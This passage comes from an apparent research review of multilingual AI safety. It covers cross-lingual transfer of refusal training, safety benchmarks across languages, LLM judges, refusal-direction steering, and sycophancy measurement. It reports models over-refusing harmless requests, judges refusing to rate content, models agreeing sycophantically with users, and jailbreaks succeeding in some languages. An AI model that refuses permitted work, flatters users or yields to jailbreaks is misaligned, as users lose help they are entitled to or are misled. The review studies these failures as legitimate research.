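The 8B model's results don't fit the conclusion in the abstract. Its unsafe-response rate, averaged over all 12 languages, was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after training on every language. Training on every language except English gave the lowest rate, 2.1%. English-only training also did better than the full mixture on one test of toxic text (1.0% against 2.2%) and equally well on another, so the result isn't limited to the RefusEU test.

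Part of the explanation may be that the smaller model often refused in the wrong language, which the test counts as safe. Before retraining, the 8B model answered 84% of low-resource requests in the language of the request. After English-only training, this fell to just under half, and to 23% in Slovak. After training in all 12 languages, it was 70%. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language, in every low-resource language.

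If every answer in the wrong language was safe, the unsafe share of the remaining answers would be about 7% after English-only training and 8.5% after training on all 12 languages. This difference is proportionally much smaller than the original one between 3.3% and 6.0%.

But wrong-language answers can't fully explain the differences in safety. In Polish, the two models answered in the right language about equally often (76% and 80%), yet their unsafe-response rates were 2.0% and 5.8%. The model trained on every language except English also used the right language nearly as often as the one trained on all 12, but gave half as many unsafe responses. The 12-language model answered only 22% of French requests in French, although its training included French refusals.

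Broken answers are another possible explanation, because a model that can't write a usable reply can't write a very harmful one. The researchers gave each model 50 harmless writing tasks per language and had another language model score the results from 1 to 5. In low-resource languages, the English-trained 8B model averaged 1.1 for correctness, compared with 1.7 for the model trained in 12 languages and 2.1 for the original model before retraining. Some columns of the published fluency and correctness scores are identical to the last digit, so at least one table probably contains copying errors. Scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, which suggests the model kept its knowledge but doesn't show that it could still write.

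Chance variation between training runs may also contribute. Adding English examples to the other 11 languages lowered the 70B model's low-resource rate from 2.9% to 0.8% but raised the 8B model's from 2.9% to 6.0%. The study has no repeated runs to show how much these figures vary.

A finished model can also be safe in many languages by refusing harmful requests in English. Krasnodębska and colleagues ran their test on seven ordinary open models. The averages below are calculated from the figures for individual languages, because some of the published averages don't match those figures.

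| Model | English | High-resource average | Low-resource average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.3% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.4% | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.7% | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 2.0% | 18.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 37.6% | 24.7% | 35.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model, and it usually replied in English with the same sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." A Latvian speaker may not understand this reply, but it contains no harmful content. Llama 3.1 8B had the clearest gap between languages, with an unsafe-response rate of 0.6% in English and 34.6% in Latvian. Its average across low-resource languages is uncertain because the study gives both 2.3% and 13.2% for Polish. Mistral Nemo's refusals were already weak in English.

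### Training in one language at a time

The researchers also trained the 8B model separately on each of the other 11 languages. Every run used the same number of examples, 2,889. The table shows four of the 12 single-language models.

| Training language | Unsafe in English | Unsafe in training language | Unsafe in Latvian | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
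| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 3.5% |
| Polish | 12.0% | 3.4% | 19.6% | 8.1% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% | 20.8% |

Refusals trained in English spread furthest to other languages, and those trained in Latvian spread least. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found in the reasoning experiment that the training language made no significant difference, so refusing appears to depend more on language than adding numbers does.

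Training in English beat training in the target language in seven of the 11 other languages. In Portuguese, Polish, Lithuanian and Latvian, the English-trained model answered in the right language about as often as the model trained on that language did, so wrong-language answers don't explain the result.

Flaws in the data might explain some of Latvian's weaker transfer. A researcher reviewed 100 examples per language, using machine translations into English for the other languages, and judged the "worse" answer dangerous in 93 of the English examples but only 63 of the Latvian ones. If the worse answer is harmless, the model has less to learn from the pair. But the count was also 63 for French and only 57 for German, and both languages transferred much better than Latvian.

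Studies of reward models have found a similar advantage for English. A reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning, so it has to recognise harmful answers but never writes refusals. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on 86,000 English preference examples, some of them about safety, and on translations of them into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They used two starting models with three billion parameters each, which gave eight comparisons between training in English and training in the language of the test.

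The English-trained reward model was better at picking the safer answer in all eight comparisons, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. In Korean, for example, the Qwen2.5 version was right 85.4% of the time after English training and 80.9% after Korean training. On ordinary Chinese chat, however, English training was 11 to 14 points worse. Hong and colleagues suggest that English training disturbs a multilingual model's internal representations least. A simpler possible explanation is that machine translation damaged the examples in the other four languages.

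In other work, preferences unrelated to safety also transferred between languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained reward models in one language and used them to improve summaries and conversation in others. In the best cases, people preferred the resulting outputs to those of unaligned models more than 70% of the time. A reward model trained in a different language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) also reports that preferences learned in English transfer without examples in the target language.

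### Teaching refusals or restoring them

Refusals may transfer less well than the Llama experiment suggests. Meta's original models refused most harmful requests in all 12 languages. Removing that behaviour may have left much of what supported it in place, including the ability to recognise harmful requests and to phrase a refusal in Czech. A few thousand English examples might then have restored the old behaviour in every language, which is easier than teaching a new one.

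Restoration alone can't explain all the results. Meta's original 8B model gave unsafe responses to about 34% of requests in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. After English-only retraining, the rates were 2.1% and 6.2%. If the training had only restored the old refusals, the rates should have returned to around a third.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested a public model that started from Meta's ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on RefusEU. On MultiJail, its unsafe-response rate was 0.0% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, none of which is in RefusEU. This could be excellent transfer, but the model may also be refusing too much, since a model that refused everything would get the same score. Every RefusEU training request is harmful and every preferred answer is a refusal, so nothing in the data discourages a model from refusing harmless requests.

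Models without earlier safety training provide a better test of whether new safety training carries across languages. mGPT and BLOOM had none before Li, Yong and Bach trained them in one language, so their improvement in other languages can't have come from restoring earlier safety behaviour. However, that improvement concerned toxic text, not refusals.

Neuwinger and colleagues studied refusals. They took harmful English requests, replaced the harmful phrases with labelled blanks and translated the result. Language models then filled the blanks with harmful phrases, or with harmless ones to make a similar but innocent request. They used these requests to train models in 44 languages, first on example answers and then with DPO, and tested them in 60. The study trained models in many languages rather than one, but 16 of the test languages never appeared in the safety data. The table gives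 unsafe-response rates for models that already had instruction tuning.

| Model | Trained languages, before | Trained languages, after | Unseen languages, before | Unseen languages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

Results improved almost as much in unseen languages as in trained ones, with some exceptions. In Apertus, the rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa.

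The researchers also trained the pretrained version of Apertus on their safety data alone. Its unsafe-response rate averaged 0.8% over the 59 languages other than English. Even if every unsafe response had come from the 16 unseen languages, the average for those languages would have been only about 3%. A model can therefore learn to refuse in languages missing from its safety data, even when it has no earlier tuning for the training to restore. However, Apertus's pretraining text may have contained refusals by other chatbots. This version also refused 12% of the harmless requests.

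The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones may transfer less well than refusal does. Averaged across languages, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B refused barely changed in the trained languages, from 4.6% before training to 4.8% after, but rose from 4.0% to 6.8% in the unseen languages. These figures probably overstate the problem, because human reviewers agreed only 65% of the time that the supposedly harmless requests were harmless.

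*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) describes a similar drawback for speakers of other languages. It compares aligned and unaligned models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, in English and five Asian and Middle Eastern languages. The aligned models lost more usefulness in most of the non-English languages than in English, and in many of those languages they also gained less safety.

### Harms that need local knowledge

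Under the three-part split, refusals should transfer worst when recognising the harm takes local knowledge. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) collected harmful requests from native speakers of eight languages, who labelled each harm as global or local. People everywhere recognise a global harm, such as a question about how to kill oneself, while a local harm depends on a particular culture or its history. One Filipino request was for reasons why the Badjao, an indigenous group that the education system has left out, shouldn't go to school.

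The researchers trained Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter model, on global harms only, local harms only or both. They trained and tested it in the same six languages, so the experiment shows whether safety training carries over between kinds of harm, not between languages. The figures below are for the model fine-tuned on the preferred answers and then trained with DPO. The untrained model's rates are calculated from the reported reductions.

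| Safety training | Harmful answers, local requests | Harmful answers, global requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 26% | about 36% |
| Global harms only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local harms only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on examples of global harms reduced local harms almost exactly as much as training on both kinds did. Training on local examples alone reduced even global harms the most. This is surprising enough to need replication, because adding global examples should not have made the model worse at handling global requests.

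Neuwinger and colleagues tested local harms in languages that had no safety training data by filling some of the blanks in their request templates with real local groups, events and institutions. In Llama 3.1 8B, safety training in other languages reduced unsafe responses to these requests from 10.5% to 1.3%.

Neither result shows that local facts transferred between languages. A model needs no information about the Badjao to detect the harm in asking why a group shouldn't go to school. In the other study, the model may have learned the local names in pretraining, or the rest of the request may have made the harm clear. Requests that look harmless without the local fact would be a harder test, but neither study reports separate results for them.

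Automated judges may lack the same local knowledge. Aakanksha and colleagues used GPT-4 to decide which answers were harmful and had native speakers check a sample covering local and global harms. After the model in the table was trained on both kinds of harm, GPT-4 judged 14.4% of its sampled answers harmful, while the native speakers judged 30.5% to be.

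## Tests of safety behaviour in finished models across languages

Outside researchers rarely know which languages a developer used for safety training, but they can send the finished model the same request in several languages and compare its answers. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) recounts studies from 2023 and 2024 that did this and found weaker refusals outside English, especially in low-resource languages. It also describes safety research as predominantly about English, citing a 2025 survey by Yong and colleagues, *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, among other work.

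### Seven languages in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a new model. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic gives separate results for seven languages. The test used 6,000 handwritten prompts, some clearly harmful and others harmless but on sensitive subjects. Lower numbers are better in every column of the table.

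| Language | Opus 4.6, harmful answers | Opus 4.6, harmless requests refused | Sonnet 4.5, harmful answers | Sonnet 4.5, harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% | 1.40% | 0.04% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% | 1.81% | 0.07% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% | 2.66% | 0.14% |
| French | 0.28% | 0.54% | 1.54% | 0.09% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% | 2.91% | 0.08% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% | 1.96% | 0.06% |
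| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% | 2.08% | 0.13% |

Sonnet 4.5, the older model, follows the traditional pattern and gives about twice as many harmful answers in Korean as in English. Opus 4.6, by contrast, gives the most harmful answers in English. The card reports no margin of error for individual languages, but the margin for all seven combined is 0.05 points, which suggests roughly 0.13 for each language. The higher English rate is therefore probably real, but many of the differences among the other six languages could be due to chance.

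Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests most often in Arabic and Hindi, so it may be quicker to refuse in those languages rather than better at recognising harm. Anthropic suggests that the model balances caution slightly differently in some languages.

Recent models score almost perfectly on these prompts, so Anthropic also built a harder set of 140,000, in which harmful requests are worded to hide their purpose and harmless ones come with elaborate justifications. It ran the harder set only in English, so neither test would detect a gap between languages that appears only on difficult requests.

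Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers the same seven languages and 16 kinds of harm. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to every conversation), 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat service, 99.53% were. The model refused none of the harmless requests in the first setting and 0.34% in the second. Anthropic says that its grading is deliberately strict and that most of the decline from the previous model came from questions about illegal drugs.

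Those figures pool all seven languages, so they could hide a high rate in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, the pooled harmful-answer rate of 5.33% could come from six languages at 4% and one at about 13%. The seven include no African language and none of the smaller European languages in which Krasnodębska and colleagues found the highest rates.

Even a gap of zero would not show that safety training had transferred, because the model may have been trained on safety examples in both languages. The card's description of the training does not list the languages of those examples, and a developer that tests every release in Arabic has an obvious reason to train in Arabic too. Experiments such as RefusEU avoid this problem because the researchers chose the training languages themselves.

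### A joint test by government institutes

Singapore's AI institute led a joint test by government AI institutes and offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They used only part of the set in some languages, including Cantonese. In all, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts.

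Human reviewers judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, but the report does not say which model is which. Results in the other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, but within about 10% to 15% of the English results. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English, although both have plenty of text.

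The type of request often mattered more than the language. Jailbreaks succeeded most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, with a gap between English and the best language of about 8% in one model and 14% in the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same category, so one model's result is a poor guide to how safe another is in that language.

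Both models are old by late 2026, and the main results come from one run per language. The test's findings about translation are more useful. Translators left English names in some prompts, mixing languages in a way few users would. Machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction.

Sometimes a correct translation still changed whether a request was harmful. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One intellectual property prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land", which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what its writers had intended. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each country instead of translating them literally.

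### Ten African languages

Azime and colleagues had the model Grok 3 describe realistic local scenarios for each country and write two harmful and two harmless English requests about each scenario. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as the UN refugee agency in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. One harmful request is for a phishing email that appears to come from the agency's Goma office, and a harmless one is about how to register a charity there. Software translated the requests into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba or Zulu, and native speakers corrected the translations.

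The resulting dataset, AfriGuard, has about 2,000 requests per language. To compare models, the researchers had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge 2,500 examples from each model. It scored how well each answer handled the risk and, separately, the quality of the answer's language. The table gives some of the scores, out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
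|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The gap in safety ranges from two points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores cover both harmless and harmful requests, so they don't show how often a model gave dangerous help. The top of the ranking is also questionable, because the judge and the best-scoring model both come from OpenAI. Vij and colleagues chose a judge from a different family to avoid such bias.

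Many of the poor answers were what Azime and colleagues call "incidental non-assistance", meaning that the model gave no harmful help only because its answer was garbled, incomplete or beside the point. AfriqueQwen3.5, a model adapted to African languages, often answered requests badly even though it could usually tell whether they were safe. When the researchers asked it only to label requests as safe or unsafe, it scored about 91% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms.

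Many guardrail models, which developers use to screen requests before a chatbot answers, did worse at this labelling task. Nearly half scored 53% or less. Some, including Llama Guard, tended to miss harmful requests in African languages, while others flagged too many harmless ones. A product that relies on such a filter could be unsafe in Hausa even if its main model is good at refusing harmful requests.

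For the strongest models, poor command of the language may soon no longer be the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists Claude Fable 5.2's Swahili performance at 99.2% of its English score, though this measures ability, not safety. Swahili is also one of the easier cases. One large web collection that Azime and colleagues consulted has 2,400 MB of Swahili text, compared with 25 MB for Twi and 5 MB for Wolof.

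### Scoring errors that vary by language

Garbled answers can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in English and refuses 95 but helps with five. In Twi it refuses 50, helps with five and produces nonsense for the other 45. Its unsafe-response rate is 5% in both languages. But among answers a reader could understand, the Twi rate is five out of 55, or 9%. That rate could rise further once a newer version learned to write proper Twi.

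Safety results depend partly on how a test scores answers. GPT-OSS-20B was the safest model in Krasnodębska and colleagues' comparison, which counted a stock English refusal as safe whatever the language of the request. On AfriGuard, which also judges whether an answer is appropriate, it scored 47.1 for safety in African languages. The two tests use different languages and requests, but their scoring rules probably explain part of the difference. Vij and colleagues let reviewers mark an answer "not applicable" when it made no sense. When one Telugu question asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, the model invented film history, then switched to English and discussed Reese Witherspoon.

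Automated judges make other mistakes. Vij and colleagues' judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages. The highest rates are at least as large as the gaps in safety between English and the other languages, so a test scored only by that judge could easily rank the languages in the wrong order.

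Most often, the judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For example, someone asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be DNA tested. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained the requirements for the sample. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human reviewer thought it encouraged the test.

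The judge did worst in Japanese and relatively well in Swahili and Malay, so its errors don't simply follow the amount of text in a language. Different institutes reviewed different languages, usually with only a few people, so some of the variation may come from how strict the reviewers were.

A model used as a judge can also refuse to evaluate an answer. Azime and colleagues tried three such models and recorded how often each refused or had its response blocked.

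| Judge | Harmful requests, English | Harmful requests, African languages | Harmless requests, English | Harmless requests, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.9% | 70.8% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.2% | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

A study that used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and dropped the missing judgments would lose over a third of the harmful cases in African languages but only a twentieth in English. These losses are probably not random, because a judge is most likely to refuse to rate the worst material. The table also suggests that some recent models are more cautious in African languages than in English, whereas the older concern was that refusals would be weaker there.

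### Agreeing with the user

Safety training is also supposed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when the evidence is against them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model a user's opinion and two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, so that they did not have to rely on garbled answers from the models. The test had 4,950 prompts in each of 38 languages, on 33 topics from entertainment to illegal activities.

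They counted a model as sycophantic if it gave the agreeing reply a higher average log-probability per token:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

*N* is the number of tokens in the reply, and *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>N</sub>* are the probabilities the model gives to those tokens, each based on the prompt and the tokens before it. Suppose the agreeing reply has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and the other has three tokens with a probability of 0.3 each. The average log probabilities are about −1.15 and −1.20, so the model counts as sycophantic on that prompt. Averaging stops the longer reply from losing just because it has more tokens.

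The researchers grouped the languages by how much training text exists for each. The five languages in the group with the least text, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from instruction-tuning data.

| Model | 19 high-resource languages | 14 low-resource languages | Five nearly absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
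| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed with users more often in the nearly absent languages. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did as well in the low-resource group (including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu) as in the high-resource group, but its rate of agreement nearly tripled in the nearly absent languages. Training in particular languages evidently helps in those languages, but the protection does not extend to every other language.

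Shah and colleagues conclude that alignment collapses in these languages, but their study can't show that safety training in particular failed to transfer. A model that understood nothing could easily choose between the two replies at random, which would put its rate near 50%. Most of the increases in the table are towards that level. The gap was also about the same whatever the subject, which is the pattern a general loss of comprehension would produce. In Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones.

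Several models had rates of over 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. These rates are harder to explain as indifference, though the agreeing replies may have used more predictable words, and translation errors could also contribute. Two volunteers per language checked the machine translations. The 90% agreement that the study reports is between the volunteers and does not measure what share of the translations they accepted.

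The researchers also found that in models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy was higher in languages whose words the model splits into more tokens. They call their results causal evidence that the tokenizer matters. However, heavily split languages also tend to have little training text, and nobody changed a tokenizer while keeping the training the same.

Larger models may also challenge users more in some languages than in others. In July 2026, Anthropic published research on the values that Claude expresses in different languages. The Decoder reports that Claude was warmest in Hindi, followed by Arabic, and more rigorous in English and Russian, where it questioned assumptions and corrected details. In Indonesian, it carried out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty, according to hilaryan's *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026). Some of this could be because people discuss different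 things in different languages, but The Week's *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* describes Claude expressing different values when it assessed the same business plan in Hindi and in Russian. A Hindi speaker with a weak plan may therefore get less useful criticism, although warmth is not the same as sycophancy.

### When should the answer change with the language?

A different answer in another language can be appropriate. Someone who asks in Japanese when the school year starts probably wants to know about Japan. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) therefore looks at cases where the model already has information about the user's background. In its example, a British user asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The answer should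 be the same in both languages because the user is the same person.

They distinguish consistency across languages from persona adherence, which means giving an answer that fits the user's stated background. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but ignores the user's background. Another model might give the Mexican answer only in Spanish, and so adhere to the persona in that language but not in the others.

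The researchers tested three open models on 391 multiple-choice items about everyday life, each in eight languages. They measured consistency with a version of Fleiss's kappa, a statistic that allows for chance agreement:

$$\kappa_S = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

*P<sub>o</sub>* is how often pairs of languages give the same answer, and *P<sub>e</sub>* is how often they would agree by chance, given how often the model picks each option. If languages agree 60% of the time and would agree 30% of the time by chance, the score is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.43. Two invalid answers never count as agreement, so a model can't score well by giving invalid answers in every language.

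They then tried to make the models more consistent with a method called C-3PO. They asked a model each question in eight languages without mentioning a user, took the most common answer and used DPO to train the model towards it in all eight. The table averages results over eight nationalities, except in the first column.

| Model | Consistency, no stated background | Consistency, background stated | The same, after C-3PO | Answers fitting the background | The same, after C-3PO |
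|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.309 | 0.324 | 0.409 | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.473 | 49.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.581 | 0.618 | 0.664 | 58.4% | 55.9% |

Telling a model the user's nationality barely improved consistency, so the language of the question still influenced the answer. C-3PO improved consistency more, but Llama's answers then fitted the user's background less often. A test of consistency alone would have shown only the improvement. A variant of C-3PO with a looser form of consensus recovered most of the loss.

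When no background was stated, consistency was higher among English, Chinese and Spanish than among the five languages with less web text (0.461 versus 0.271 in Qwen, and 0.625 versus 0.565 in Gemma). Resck and colleagues caution that script, region and translation quality also differ between these groups. They have not tested larger commercial models, which may follow a stated background better.

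The institutes' reviewers found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi avoided a blunt "no", which they attributed to local ideas of politeness. This difference in wording is harmless if the model still withholds the dangerous information. Sometimes the decision to refuse should also vary, as with a poem that is out of copyright in one country but not in another. That decision depends on where the user is, which the language of the request indicates only roughly. Resck and colleagues recommend training for consistency only when the user's background is explicit, and checking beforehand that the training does not favour one country's answers.

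## Studies of how refusal is represented across languages

When a model answers a harmful request in Yoruba, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Because the output looks the same in both cases, researchers try to tell them apart by comparing the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, across languages. Outsiders can do this only with open-weight models, and most of those studied have 7 to 30 billion parameters.

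### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h_l(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h_l(x)$$

Here *H* is a set of harmful requests, *N* is a set of harmless ones, and *h<sub>l</sub>*(*x*) is the model's activation at layer *l* at the end of request *x*.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose two harmful requests produce (6, 3) and (4, 5), which average (5, 4), and two harmless ones produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), which average (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the refusal direction, (4, 3), which has length 5. A request's score is how far its activation lies along this direction. The first harmful request scores (6 × 4 + 3 × 3) / 5, or 6.6, and the first harmless one scores 1.6.

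A direction that separates the two groups may have nothing to do with refusing, despite its name. Researchers therefore also strengthen the direction while the model is running and check whether the model refuses more often.

They compare languages using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for unrelated ones, and ignores length. If the direction in another language were (2, 1.5), its cosine similarity with the English one would be 1, although harm would shift the activations only half as far as in English.

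### Parallel directions, uneven refusals

Xinpeng Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They used Google Translate to translate harmful requests from English safety tests and harmless ones from a general instruction dataset into 13 other languages, and called the resulting dataset PolyRefuse.

The refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages. When the researchers strengthened the English, German or Thai direction, three models refused almost all harmful requests in most of the 14 languages. Yoruba was the main exception. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening the English direction cut compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

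The models therefore seem to use much of the same mechanism across languages to turn a sign of harm into a refusal. This fits the earlier finding that preference tuning in English alone restored most refusals in other languages.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for each request is

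$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance from requests of the same kind and *b* its average distance from requests of the other kind. A request 2 units from its own group and 4 from the other scores 0.5. A score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, separation | Gemma 2 9B, compliance | Gemma 2 9B, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
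| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Gemma's results fit this explanation, but Llama's don't. In Llama, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5 7B shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Yoruba's harmful requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the two groups are not well separated. If so, the silhouette score is a poor test of their explanation.

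### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) says that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik (closely related to Persian but written in Cyrillic), and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | After strengthening the English direction | Separation |
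|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

Strengthening the English refusal direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, while the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik requests had little effect on refusals in any language, including their own.

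Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction is universal only to a degree that depends on how well the model already refuses in a language. However, the comparison used layer 30, while the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at around layers 20 to 25.

The method may also have made the Bashkir and Tajik directions look weaker than they are. Ivanova followed Wang and colleagues' procedure, which discards the harmful requests that the model leans towards answering and computes a direction from the rest. Since the model complied with about nine in ten requests in these two languages, few may have been left to average.

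The compliance rates also overstate the danger, because they count every answer that isn't a refusal. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of harmful requests, but only 16% of its answers were harmful. The difference could be larger in languages that the model writes badly. Ivanova, who has no native knowledge of the three target languages, machine-translated the requests and checked them using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

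### Is the harm missing or ignored?

Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions about low-resource languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports that very little of the English refusal signal appeared in Amharic, Hausa, Swahili or Twi. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that harmful and harmless requests remained easy to tell apart in all 23 languages tested, even where models rarely refused.

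Oppong and colleagues measured the retained component, the share of the English direction that appears in the corresponding difference for another language:

$$\text{retained component} = 100 \times \frac{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{target}}}{r_{\text{en}} \cdot r_{\text{en}}}$$

For literal translations, it was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language pairs, and negative in six. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1 8B, at 27%.

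Aziz and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher along the refusal direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the weakest results for low-resource languages were far above 0.5.

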